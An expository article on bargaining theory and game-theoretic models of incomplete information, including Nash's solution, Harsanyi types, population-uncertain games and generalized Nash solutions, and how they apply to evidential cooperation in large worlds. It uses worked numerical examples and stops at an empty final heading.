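# Bargaining with Complete and Incomplete Information When Agents Do Not Know Who Their Cooperators Are

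## What does a bargaining problem look like when everyone knows everyone else?

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory and economics, studies agents who could all gain from an agreement but would each prefer a different one. Examples include an employer and a union negotiating wages, or two states negotiating a tariff. The oldest models assume complete information, which means that every agent knows who the others are, what they can do and what they want, and that all of this is common knowledge (everyone knows that the others know it, and so on). Models with incomplete information drop some of these assumptions. In the most extreme case, agents do not know who they are cooperating with at all. A small literature on this case has developed since 2017 under the name evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and it borrows much of its theory from the economics of ordinary bargaining.

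### Nash's model

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Nash assumed two people who are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, each with "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". In his example, Bill and Jack can swap their belongings but have no money. A utility is a number for how much someone wants a thing, and Nash assumed that the utilities of separate items add up.

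| Item | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

If the two fail to agree, each keeps what he has, which is worth 12 to Bill and 6 to Jack. This pair of utilities, (12, 6), is the disagreement point. Every possible swap, and every lottery over swaps, such as a coin toss between two of them, produces another pair. All these pairs make up the feasible set. The lotteries fill the gaps between the swaps and make the set convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off.

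Formally, a bargaining problem consists of a set of agents, a feasible set and a disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs every agent's consent, whereas any single agent can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. No agent will therefore accept less than it would get at the disagreement point, and anything it gets above that is its gains from trade.

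Plenty of swaps leave both men better off. To single one out, Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. Textbooks now usually give four:

1. Efficiency. The agents do not settle for an outcome if they could improve on it for one of them at no cost to the other.
2. Symmetry. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents gain the same amount. For Nash this expressed equal bargaining skill.
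3. Scale invariance. The units in which anyone measures an agent's utility make no difference to the outcome. (Nash built this into his notion of utility and did not list it separately.)
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the agents would choose some outcome from a large set, and some of the other outcomes then become unavailable, they still choose it.

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, observes that when two people with the same utility function split a pie, efficiency and symmetry alone imply that each gets half. Scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives extend this solution to asymmetric problems.

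Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. The agents choose the feasible outcome, at least as good for each as disagreement, that maximises the product of their gains,

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities they reach and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their utilities at the disagreement point. With more agents the product has one factor for each.

To prove this, we shift and rescale both utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two agents and has one side on the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. If that square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry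 would leave (1, 1) as the only solution. Cutting the square down to the real feasible set removes only alternatives that the agents had not chosen, so (1, 1) is still the solution.

In the solution for Bill and Jack, Bill gives up the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum but a smaller product (56). Nash's rule maximises the product. Maximising the sum would not be sensible, because rescaling one man's utilities can change which trade has the largest sum.

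Economists dispute whether removed alternatives are irrelevant, and according to Kıbrıs this dispute led to the best-known rival rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived that rule from a different set of axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Under it, each agent gains the same fraction of the most it could have gained without pushing anyone below the disagreement point.

Models in which the agents haggle also support Nash's solution. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, as Rasmusen describes it, two players take turns proposing how to split a pie that shrinks with every rejection. In the only equilibrium in which every threat is credible, the first proposer asks for slightly more than half and the other accepts at once. Rubinstein's players also have complete information, so each knows how impatient the other is. The more impatient player gets less.

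### Alice and Bob

Bill and Jack exchange goods. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works with an example, derived from one by Stuart Armstrong, in which the agents exchange effort. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend any part of it on Alice's aims and the rest on Bob's. Alice's utility is just the number of units that the two of them spend on her. Bob's has diminishing returns: the more an agent has already produced for him, the more the next bit costs, so that an agent who spends $x$ units on Bob gives him $\sqrt{2x}$. If Alice spends $a$ units on Bob, and Bob spends $b$ units on himself, their utilities are

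$$u_A = (10 - a) + (5 - b), \qquad u_B = \sqrt{2a} + \sqrt{2b}.$$

Both payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each is the sum of one contribution from Alice's action and one from Bob's. So how much Alice's action benefits Bob does not depend on what Bob does for himself.

Acting alone, Alice spends all 10 units on herself and Bob spends all 5 on himself. She gets 10 and he gets $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Treutlein uses this outcome as the disagreement point, though other choices are possible if agents can make threats.

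The outcome (10, 3.16) is wasteful. Alice has spent nothing on Bob, and half a unit from her would give him a whole unit of utility. Bob's spending on himself is well into diminishing returns, so he would lose only $\sqrt{10} - \sqrt{8} \approx 0.33$ by moving one unit of resource to Alice. If they do both, they reach (10.5, 3.83).

This works because the two of them were trading off the utilities at different rates. For an agent who already spends $x$ units on Bob, a little more spending produces $1/\sqrt{2x}$ of utility for Bob per unit, and it always costs Alice one. Bob starts at a rate of about 0.32. Alice, who has not begun, can produce the first scraps of utility for him at almost no cost. As long as the rates differ, the agent who can help Bob more cheaply should do more of it and the other should do less, and both come out ahead. The improvements run out when the rates are equal,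 which in this example means $a = b$. (Economists call these rates marginal rates of substitution.)

So let each spend the same amount $x$ on Bob. Alice then has $15 - 2x$ and Bob has $2\sqrt{2x}$. The compromises worth considering run from $x = 2.5$, where Bob gets 4.47 and Alice gains nothing, to $x = 1.25$, where Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gains nothing. To find Nash's point between them, maximise

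$$(5 - 2x)(2\sqrt{2x} - \sqrt{10}).$$

Writing $s$ for $\sqrt{2x}$ turns this into $(5 - s^2)(2s - \sqrt{10})$. Its derivative is zero when $3s^2 - \sqrt{10}\,s - 5 = 0$, which gives $s = (\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{70})/6 \approx 1.921$ and $x = s^2/2 \approx 1.846$. Each agent spends about 1.85 units on Bob and the rest on Alice. Alice ends with 11.31 and Bob with 3.84, gains of 1.31 and 0.68. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives almost the same outcome here, about (11.30, 3.85).

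Treutlein proves a general version of the point about rates, for any number of agents with additively separable utilities. If all of them maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal. If any two of them use different relative weights, the outcome is not Pareto optimal, at least where the boundary of what each agent can produce is smooth. At the Nash solution, Alice and Bob both act as if one unit of his utility were worth 1.92 of hers. Once they know that rate, Alice can use it to divide her 10 units and Bob to divide his 5 without further communication, and their choices together produce the Nash solution.

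In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, the paper that introduced ECL, Oesterheld (2017) also argues that everyone should maximise one impartially weighted sum, but the weights are hard to choose. One way to set them without bargaining theory is to divide each agent's utilities by their variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that an agent can lose by this, and gives a case with two agents who each have utility 0 if they do not compromise. After the division by variance, the outcome with the highest total gives the first agent −1 and the second 3, so the first would do better to stay out. This seems a decisive objection to variance weights as a general rule, and it means that the weights have to account for how each agent would fare without the deal.

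### What Alice had to know

Alice relied on knowing a lot about Bob, including that he exists. If he does not, the 1.85 units she spends on his aims bring her nothing, and she is left with 8.15 instead of 10.

Bob's 5 units determine both what he can offer Alice and how well he does without her. If she wrongly believes that he has 10, the same method leads her to spend 3.69 units on him. Bob knows what he really has, so he keeps 1.85 for himself and spends 3.15 on her, and Alice finishes with 9.46. Although Bob is willing to trade and does exactly what the correct solution requires, she is worse off than if she had ignored him.

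His utility function also matters. If it had been linear like hers, acting alone would have given (10, 5), which is already Pareto optimal, and they would have had nothing to trade. Even a mistake about someone's attitude to risk changes the terms. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union bargains with a candidate country over a tariff $t$ between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is $1 - t$ and the candidate's is $t$, and Nash's solution is a tariff of one half. If the candidate's utility is instead $\sqrt{t}$, it ranks the tariffs in the same order but is more averse to risk, and the solution falls to one third.

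Finally, Alice counted on Bob to do his part. This was an assumption about the agreement rather than a piece of information, because agreements in a bargaining problem are binding. Without that assumption, the two face the following choices.

| | Bob keeps to the deal | Bob spends everything on himself |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps to the deal | Alice 11.31, Bob 3.84 | Alice 8.15, Bob 5.08 |
| Alice spends everything on herself | Alice 13.15, Bob 1.92 | Alice 10, Bob 3.16 |

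Alice and Bob are in a prisoner's dilemma. Alice gets more by spending everything on herself, whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. But if both do this, they lose the gains from trade.

Bob needs to know the same things about Alice, and each needs to know that the other knows them. If Bob suspects that Alice is wrong about his resources, he can't work out what she will spend on him, even if he knows everything about her resources and aims.

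Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied the case in which such knowledge is missing. He complained that game theory had dealt almost entirely with complete information, although people in real economic, political and military situations often lack it. He defined a game as having incomplete information if any player lacks full information about its rules. Players may not know what physical results their actions will have, how much they or others value those results, or which actions are open to whom. Ignorance of someone's resources can be described in more than one of these ways. For example, an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has may be uncertain about what damage the enemy's fire will do, or about whether the enemy can fire a given number of guns. Harsanyi showed that all such cases can be reduced to ignorance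 about payoffs. An action that an agent cannot take, for instance, is equivalent to one that it could take but that would always be disastrous for it.

Information is imperfect, rather than incomplete, when a player has not seen some earlier move, including a move made by chance. A poker player who knows the rules and the stakes but not the other players' cards has complete but imperfect information. A bidder at an auction who does not know what the painting is worth to the other bidders has incomplete information, even if she has heard every bid. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Harsanyi's method treats an agent's private information as its "type" and so turns incomplete information into imperfect information.

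In ECL, an agent knows almost nothing of what Alice knew about Bob. The idea starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent faces an exact copy of itself. The agent knows that the copy will choose as it does, so evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they are evidence for as well as by what they cause, recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory, on its standard reading, recommends defecting, and someone who accepts that advice has little reason to take ECL seriously. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains agents beyond the reach of any signal from Earth who reason enough like humans for a human's choice to be evidence about theirs, and some of them will want different things. Oesterheld concludes that people should give weight to the values of such agents, because doing so makes it more likely that those agents do the same in return. Treutlein thinks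 bargaining theory is a natural place to look for the terms of this compromise, even though nobody negotiates it, because the agents have to arrive at it separately and others may also hit upon a simple rule with plausible axioms behind it. But Nash's formula needs a feasible set and a disagreement point, and here the number of agents, their resources and their values are all unknown. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an explainer for newcomers, Chi Nguyen and colleagues grant that humans today have almost no hope of working out the exact values of an alien civilisation. They rely instead on broad guesses, such as that agents who think about ECL at all would rather have more resources than fewer.

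## How can an agent model not knowing who its cooperators are?

An agent in Alice's position may not know what the other agent wants, what it has to offer, or what it believes about her. She may also not know whether it exists, how many such agents there are, or whether any of them would keep to a compromise. Economists have had a standard way to model unknown aims, resources and beliefs since the 1960s, and an unknown number of players since the 1990s. Uncertainty about who cooperates at all matters most in the literature on ECL.

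If Alice keeps to the deal, she ends with 8.15 whether Bob does not exist or exists but keeps everything for himself. Her expected payoff therefore depends only on the probability $\pi$ that Bob both exists and keeps to the deal. On the terms worked out earlier, it is $8.15 + 3.15\pi$, which is more than the 10 she gets alone only if $\pi$ is above about 0.59. That is a high probability to assign to an alien nobody has observed, but the threshold can be far lower when there are many possible partners.

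### Harsanyi's types

Suppose Alice and Bob each have either 10 units of resources (rich) or 5 (poor), and neither knows which the other has. Alice's best choice depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to be rich. It also depends on her estimate of how likely Bob thinks she is to be rich, since his belief affects what he will do, and so on without end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information. With $n$ players, each has to form $n-1$ expectations about the others' payoffs and then $(n-1)^2$ expectations about their expectations. With a million players, this second step alone requires about a trillion expectations per player.

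Harsanyi avoided the regress by imagining a lottery that takes place before the game. The lottery gives each player a type, which is a full description of the player's private information, including its payoffs and its beliefs. Everyone knows the odds of the lottery, but each player sees only its own type. These odds are the common prior. They might look like this:

| | Bob rich | Bob poor |
|---|---|---|
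| Alice rich | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Alice poor | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If Alice is rich, she concludes that Bob is rich with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. She also knows that Bob would assign a probability of 0.8 to her being rich if he is rich, and 0.2 if he is poor. She therefore expects him to assign a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to her being rich. Beliefs of every higher order follow from the same four numbers, so a modeler doesn't have to specify them separately.

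Such a lottery can determine much more than wealth. In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price, and the lottery determines each firm's costs and finances and how much it learns about its rival. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, later constructed a space of types large enough to represent every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, so assuming that agents have types rules out very little by itself.

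The common prior is a stronger assumption. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part III*, Harsanyi showed that if there is a prior from which everyone's beliefs follow, it is essentially unique. Some combinations of beliefs have no such prior, and civilisations with no contact probably would not share one.

### Players who may not exist

Formally, a game has a fixed list of players from the start. Harsanyi's lottery decides what Bob is like, but Bob is always one of the players. Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version in which every possible type is a separate player. If Alice has two possible types and Bob has three, the game has five players. All five choose a strategy, and then a lottery picks one Alice and one Bob to be active. The other three get nothing.

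In this version, some players never take part, but some Bob is always active. To model the possibility of no Bob, one can add a type whose actions affect nobody, which Milchtaich (2004) calls a "dummy" type in *Random-Player Games*. If Alice thinks Bob exists with probability 0.3, she assigns the dummy type probability 0.7 and reasons as before.

This works well for a short list of possible partners, but it needs care when the agent itself might not have existed. Milchtaich imagines that there is either one player or a million identical ones, with equal probability. In the usual model, players have beliefs in every possible state of the world, even states in which they do not exist. If nobody has private information, those beliefs must match the prior, so a player gives probability one half to there being others. Milchtaich considers this plainly wrong, because one state has a million times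 as many players as the other, so any given player should put the odds that others exist at a million to one.

In a game whose players are drawn by a known lottery, this is ordinary conditional probability. Philosophers dispute whether people may treat their own existence as evidence about the size of the universe in the same way.

If the types of the players are drawn independently of one another and of their number, the general rule is simple. Let $P(N = k)$ be the prior probability that there are $k$ players in all. Given that a player exists, the probability that it has $k$ companions is

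$$\frac{(k+1)\,P(N=k+1)}{E[N]},$$

where $E[N]$ is the expected number of players. The factor $k+1$ is there because a larger population contains more players who could be asking the question.

Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, defined a general class of games in which the number of players is random, and singled out the case in which it has a Poisson distribution. A Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$ gives $k$ players a probability of $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. Putting this into the rule above gives

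$$\frac{(k+1)}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k+1}}{(k+1)!} = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!},$$

which is the distribution we started with. If an outside observer expects ten players, a player also expects ten, not counting itself. Myerson called this property environmental equivalence and showed that, among games with population uncertainty, only Poisson games have it. In these games nobody has to work out separately how the world looks to each participant.

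Players in such a game cannot single each other out. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, explain that no commonly known feature distinguishes two players of the same type, so the others must expect the same behaviour from both. The same is true in ECL, where Alice can have a policy towards aliens who value art, but not towards one alien in particular.

It is less clear whether the Poisson distribution itself suits ECL. It fits rare events that happen independently in many places, and the origin of civilisations might be like that if we knew the rate. But we don't know the rate, and if life arises easily in one region, it probably does in the others. Myerson's extended Poisson games allow for this by first drawing a state of the world and then the number of players from a Poisson distribution that depends on the state. A player's own existence is then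 evidence for states with more players, as in Milchtaich's example, and environmental equivalence no longer holds.

A simpler alternative is to number the potential players 1, 2, 3 and so on, and make most of them dummies. Milchtaich proves that in such a model, if the number of real players has no upper bound, they cannot all hold the same beliefs about how many others there are, even if they are identical in every other way.

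### Slots that any type can fill

Treutlein adapts Harsanyi's types to ECL. Each player is a separate universe containing a civilisation that can take part in ECL. Its type specifies what the civilisation values and how far it can promote the values of each type. Treutlein describes the players as "vessels", or slots that any type can fill. Everyone knows the number of slots, $n$, and the prior over types, but not which type fills each of the other slots.

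Two assumptions simplify the model. The first is that utilities are additively separable, as they were for Alice and Bob. This excludes agents who care about the average welfare of everyone in the universe, and agents who value a good less the more of it exists elsewhere. The second is anonymity, which means that what one agent contributes to another, and how likely an agent is to have a given type, depend on the types involved and not on which slots the agents are in. Types can still be dependent under anonymity, so an agent may well think that most others resemble it.

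Write $p(t' \mid t)$ for the probability that an agent of type $t$ gives to any other agent having type $t'$, and $u_{t',t}(a_{t'})$ for what an agent of type $t'$ contributes to an agent of type $t$ by taking action $a_{t'}$. If every type $t'$ takes its action $a_{t'}$, an agent of type $t$ expects

$$EU_t = u_{t,t}(a_t) + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\,u_{t',t}(a_{t'}).$$

The first term is what the agent does for itself. The second is what it expects from the other $n-1$ agents, including those of its own type.

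Treutlein assumes the number of agents $n$ is known, but additive separability makes this assumption easy to relax. The product $(n-1)p(t' \mid t)$ is the expected number of other agents of type $t'$. An agent that is unsure how many others exist, or whether a particular one does, can replace this product with its own expected number of others of that type, without changing the rest of the formula.

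One of Treutlein's examples has two types and two actions, with these contributions:

| Action | To an agent of one's own type | To an agent of the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the compromise | 2 | 2 |
| Pursue one's own aims | 3 | 0 |

Suppose each agent thinks every other agent is equally likely to be of either type, and all agents make the same choice. With two agents, the compromise gives each an expected 2 + 2 = 4. If both pursue their own aims, each expects 3 from itself and 1.5 from the other, because the other may share its aims. The total is 4.5, so the compromise is worse. With $n$ agents, each expects $2n$ from the compromise and $1.5(n+1)$ if all pursue their own aims. These are equal when $n = 3$, and the compromise is better with four or more agents.

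### When a compromise pays

Let $L_t$ be what an agent of type $t$ loses in its own slot by compromising instead of pursuing its own aims, and $G_{t',t}$ what it gains from each agent of another type $t'$ that compromises. In the example $L_t$ is 1 and $G_{t',t}$ is 2. Taking the expected utility without the compromise away from the expected utility with it, type $t$ does at least as well with the compromise if

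$$(n-1)\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\,G_{t',t} \;\geq\; \bigl(1 + (n-1)\,p(t \mid t)\bigr)\,L_t.$$

The agent counts the loss $L_t$ once for itself and once for every other agent that it expects to be of its type, because ECL assumes that agents of the same type choose alike. Without the compromise, they would all work full-time for their shared aims, so when they compromise, the agent loses something in each of their slots as well as in its own.

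Dividing by $n-1$ leaves a lone term $L_t/(n-1)$, which becomes negligible as $n$ grows. In a large population the condition is therefore

$$\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\,G_{t',t} \;\geq\; p(t \mid t)\,L_t.$$

The belief-weighted gain from other types compromising must be at least as large as the belief-weighted loss from one's own type compromising. In the example, the gain is ½ × 2 = 1 and the loss is ½ × 1 = 0.5. The summary of Treutlein's paper prints this condition with the compromise and the default swapped on one side, but a later derivation in the paper has the correct signs.

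An agent's actions in its own universe have dropped out, leaving only its beliefs about the others. If it is certain that they all share its type, it has nobody to trade with. If it gives some type a probability of zero, that type cannot benefit it. Between these extremes, the size of the gains depends on these probabilities and on how much the types must give up to help each other.

The lone term is negligible only if the agent expects many others like itself. Treutlein warns that this condition can fail if there are about as many types as agents. In a population of a million with a million different value systems, an agent may expect only about one other agent of its own type, however large $n$ is. The agent's own slot is then still a large part of its loss, and each of the other agents must divide its help among a million sets of values.

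### Cooperators and everyone else

So far every agent has been a cooperator. Treutlein drops this assumption by splitting each type into two subtypes, cooperators and non-cooperators, with the same values and resources. Cooperators all reason the same way, so one cooperator's choice is evidence about what the others will do. Non-cooperators act independently of them.

Since the choices of non-cooperators do not vary with the agent's own, they contribute the same amount to it whether or not it compromises. Their contributions cancel out of the comparison. Let $r_{t'}$ be the share of cooperators that the agent expects among agents of type $t'$. The condition for a cooperator of type $t$ is then

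$$\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\,r_{t'}\,G_{t',t} \;\geq\; \Bigl(p(t \mid t)\,r_t + \frac{1}{n-1}\Bigr)L_t.$$

If the share is the same number $r$ in every type, we can divide both sides by it:

$$\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\,G_{t',t} \;\geq\; \Bigl(p(t \mid t) + \frac{1}{(n-1)\,r}\Bigr)L_t.$$

The share now appears only in $(n-1)r$, the expected number of other cooperators. If that number is large, the term containing it is negligible, and the condition becomes the same as for a population of only cooperators. A low share reduces the agent's gains and the losses from its own type's compromise in the same proportion.

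The table applies this to the payoffs from the example. In the first two rows, the agent has a million others around it, half of each type. In the last row, it has one partner, who is certain to be of the other type.

| Others | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million, of whom 1% of each type cooperate | 10,000 | 5,001 | +4,999 |
| A million, of whom 90% of the agent's own type and 40% of the other type cooperate | 400,000 | 450,001 | −50,001 |
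| One partner, who cooperates with probability 1% | 0.02 | 1 | −0.98 |

An agent with a single partner bears the full loss from its own concession for a 1% chance of a return, whereas an agent with a million others bears the same loss once and has 5,000 cooperators of the other type to make up for it.

The second row has far more cooperators than the first, yet the agent does worse. Under the compromise, it loses 1 from each cooperator of its own type and gains 2 from each of the other type, so the compromise makes it worse off once cooperators are more than twice as common among its own type as among the other. Treutlein thinks an agent may well expect such an imbalance, because it may find it easier to believe that agents who share its values also make decisions the way it does.

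Treutlein shows that in a large population, an agent can take all this into account by adjusting its beliefs about types, so a different prior can replace the subtypes in the model. In the second row, the agent can ignore the non-cooperators and act as if 69% of the other agents were of its own type and 31% were of the other type, since these are the proportions among the cooperators.

These expected values are the same whether 1% is the share of agents who are cooperators or the probability that all of them are. Suppose that either all million agents are cooperators or none are, and that the agent gives the first possibility a probability of 1%. It still expects 5,000 cooperators of each type, and the net gain is still 4,999. But it now has a 99% chance of giving up 1 unit for nothing and a 1% chance of gaining about 500,000. Someone who distrusts arguments from small probabilities of huge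 payoffs therefore has a reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Do the others really act independently?

All of this assumes that the non-cooperators' contributions cancel out, which requires them to act independently of the agent. That is a safe assumption for some non-cooperators. If utilities are additively separable, a non-cooperator who considers only what its actions cause will pursue its own aims whatever it believes about the others, so its choice never varies and nothing can be evidence about it.

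De Sinopoli and colleagues also include agents with fixed behaviour, which they call automata, but payoffs in their game are not additively separable. In one of their examples, people decide whether to join an online platform. Staying out is worth 0.6, and joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise. One person in seven always joins, one in seven never does, and the rest have to decide. If the expected number of people is above about 6.4, the undecided should join whatever the other undecided people do, because the chance that at least one person who always joins is present is then above 0.6. Agents whose behaviour never changes can therefore determine what everyone else should do in this game, whereas in Treutlein's model they only add a constant to the other agents' payoffs.

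But many agents other than the cooperators will not be automata. Some may help strangers out of custom or sympathy, and others may reason a little like the agent, but not closely enough to count as cooperators. In a footnote, Treutlein doubts that full independence is realistic. An agent might think that if it cooperates, these other agents are less likely to.

A small dependence of this kind would greatly change the agent's expected gain. In the first row of the table there are 990,000 non-cooperators, 495,000 of each type. Suppose some of them compromise for reasons of their own, and that the agent's cooperation is evidence that each is one percentage point less likely to do so. The agent then expects 4,950 fewer compromises from the other type, a loss of 9,900, and 4,950 fewer from its own type, a gain of 4,950. The net loss of 4,950 cancels almost all of its original gain. If its cooperation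 were instead evidence that each is one percentage point more likely to compromise, the gain would nearly double.

Within the model, a low share of cooperators does no harm, but the rarer they are, the more this result depends on exactly how everyone else behaves. When the share is as low as 1%, the result holds only if the other 99% are very close to independent, and nobody has a way to measure whether they are.

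### Agents that nobody expects

Treutlein draws on Stuart Armstrong's work on acausal trade (deals between agents who cannot affect each other). Armstrong's model has separate rooms, and the agent in room $i$ exists with probability $p_i$ and has its own utility function. It acts only in its room, where it can give up some of its own utility to benefit the agents in other rooms. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong counts a deal as fair if both sides get the same benefit, and he assumes that agents have no obligations to those they might have been.

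Armstrong points out that an agent in such a world cannot tell the others that it exists. They have only a general statistical picture of what kinds of agents are likely to exist. If an agent is unusual, they will not have planned for it, and it can do nothing to change that.

An unusual agent may even know that its type is more common than the others think. Suppose that in a population of a million, a type has one member with probability 99% and 10,000 members with probability 1%. The other agents expect about 100 members, or 0.01% of the population. An agent of this type that counts its own existence as evidence, as Milchtaich's players do, becomes 99% sure that there are 10,000 members and expects its type to make up about 1% of the population. Only members of its type can make this inference, and they have nothing to trade with each other because they want the same things.

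This disagreement can prevent a deal that the rest of the population would consider fair. Suppose each member of the unusual type gives up 1 unit and thereby provides 2 for each of the others. If the others think such agents make up 0.01% of the population, they can give up at most 0.0002 each in return without losing overall. Small concessions can provide much more than the giver loses, so suppose this one provides 0.002 for the unusual type. By the others' estimate, the unusual type gains, because its members receive 0.002 from nearly every agent and lose 1 unit from only 0.01% of agents, an average loss of 0.0001. But the members think they make up 1% of the population, so they estimate the average loss at 0.01, five times what they receive.

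Rarity alone would not have this effect. If everyone agreed that the type made up 0.01% of the population, its members would expect little from each of the others but would also count few losses from their own kind.

An agent can also be unusual in how it makes decisions. Armstrong imagines a large group of humans who all want the same thing, one of whom will be given control over humanity's actions. By coincidence, the person chosen makes decisions in a way unconnected to how the others make theirs. Distant agents cannot know this, so they will treat humanity the same way whatever that person decides, and the person may do best to ignore them. In Treutlein's terms, this person is a non-cooperator in a population of cooperators. Humanity could not exploit this by deliberately choosing such a person, because distant agents could then expect the choice. Armstrong adds that if every agent were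 unusual enough, with sufficiently distinct aims, there might be no acausal trade.

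## What is a fair division when each agent could be one of several types?

Nash's formula has one factor for each agent. If Bob could be rich or poor, he has two possible gains, and the formula doesn't specify how to combine them. Economists have extended it in several ways, which lead to different divisions.

The simplest approach is to apply Nash's solution separately to each combination of types. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, use an example to show what is wrong with this. A laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier bargain over the profit from a future laptop. The manufacturer knows whether its other components will be old or new, and the supplier knows the same about its chip. Each thinks the other's hardware is equally likely to be old or new. Old components cannot take advantage of a new chip, so a laptop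 with old components earns 12 million dollars with either chip. New components earn 15 million with a new chip but only 9 million with an old one, because the two are poorly compatible. Both sides will see all the hardware by the time production starts, so they can sign a contingent contract, which sets a separate division for each of the four combinations of components and chip.

The manufacturer is risk-neutral, so its utility is the money it gets. The supplier is risk-averse and gets a utility of $\sqrt{x}$ from $x$ million. If the profit is $m$ million and the supplier's utility is $v$, the supplier gets $v^2$ million and the Nash product is $(m - v^2)v$. This is largest when $v^2 = m/3$, so the supplier gets a third of the profit in each case. The table compares this with two other solutions, which the rest of the section explains.

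| Payment to the supplier (millions of dollars) | Old components, old chip | Old components, new chip | New components, old chip | New components, new chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, case by case | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Harsanyi and Selten | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Myerson | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Total profit | 12 | 12 | 9 | 15 |

Under the first contract, a supplier with an old chip gets either 4 million or 3 million, depending on the manufacturer's components, which the supplier knows nothing about. The supplier values this gamble at only about 3.48 million. If the contract paid it 3.5 million for certain, and paid a supplier with a new chip 4.5 million instead of either 4 or 5 million, the supplier would be better off with either chip. The manufacturer would still expect 8 million with either kind of components. So the first contract exposes the supplier to a risk that benefits nobody.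 De Clippel and colleagues show that almost every bargaining problem with a smooth feasible set has this defect. Each division is efficient for its own case, but the contract as a whole is inefficient when the agents sign it, because at that point each knows only its own type.

### Harsanyi and Selten's solution

Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, kept Nash's idea of maximising a product but gave each type its own factor. Let $U_i(t)$ be what agent $i$ expects to get if its type is $t$, $d_i(t)$ what that type gets without an agreement, and $p_i(t)$ the type's prior probability. The agents choose the feasible outcome that maximises

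$$\prod_i \prod_t \bigl(U_i(t) - d_i(t)\bigr)^{p_i(t)}.$$

In the laptop example, this pays the supplier 4 million in all four cases. The manufacturer does not know which chip the supplier has, so moving money from one type of supplier to the other does not change the manufacturer's expected profit. The product is therefore largest when both types of supplier get the same amount. A supplier with a new chip gets nothing extra for it, even though a new chip raises the average profit from 10.5 million to 13.5 million.

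Harsanyi and Selten derived the formula from versions of Nash's conditions and two new axioms. Under the first new axiom, splitting a type in a way that affects nobody's payoffs should not change the solution. For example, suppose we divide suppliers with an old chip into those with white offices and those with blue offices. If every type had a factor of equal weight, these suppliers would now have two factors instead of one and would get a larger share. Using prior probabilities as exponents prevents this. If a type with probability $p$ and gain $g$ splits into two equal halves, its factor $g^p$ becomes $g^{p/2} \times g^{p/2}$, which is the same number.

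The other axiom is about mixing probability matrices, tables that give the probability of each combination of types, like the one for rich and poor Alice and Bob. If a feasible set has the same solution under two such tables, it must have that solution under any weighted average of them. The formula satisfies the axiom because the logarithm of the product is a sum of the logarithms of the gains, weighted by probability. An outcome that maximises this sum for both tables also maximises it for any weighted average of them.

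Weidner (1992), in *The generalized Nash bargaining solution and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, asked whether such axioms still single out the formula when agents bargain over mechanisms, which are procedures that take each agent's report of its type and return an outcome. Weidner found that a set of axioms determines the solution uniquely if types are independent, but that Harsanyi and Selten's axioms cannot be used if types are dependent. This is a serious limitation for ECL, where types may well be dependent. In that case, an agent can still calculate the weighted product, but it can't use these axioms to justify it.

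### Should a rarer type count for less?

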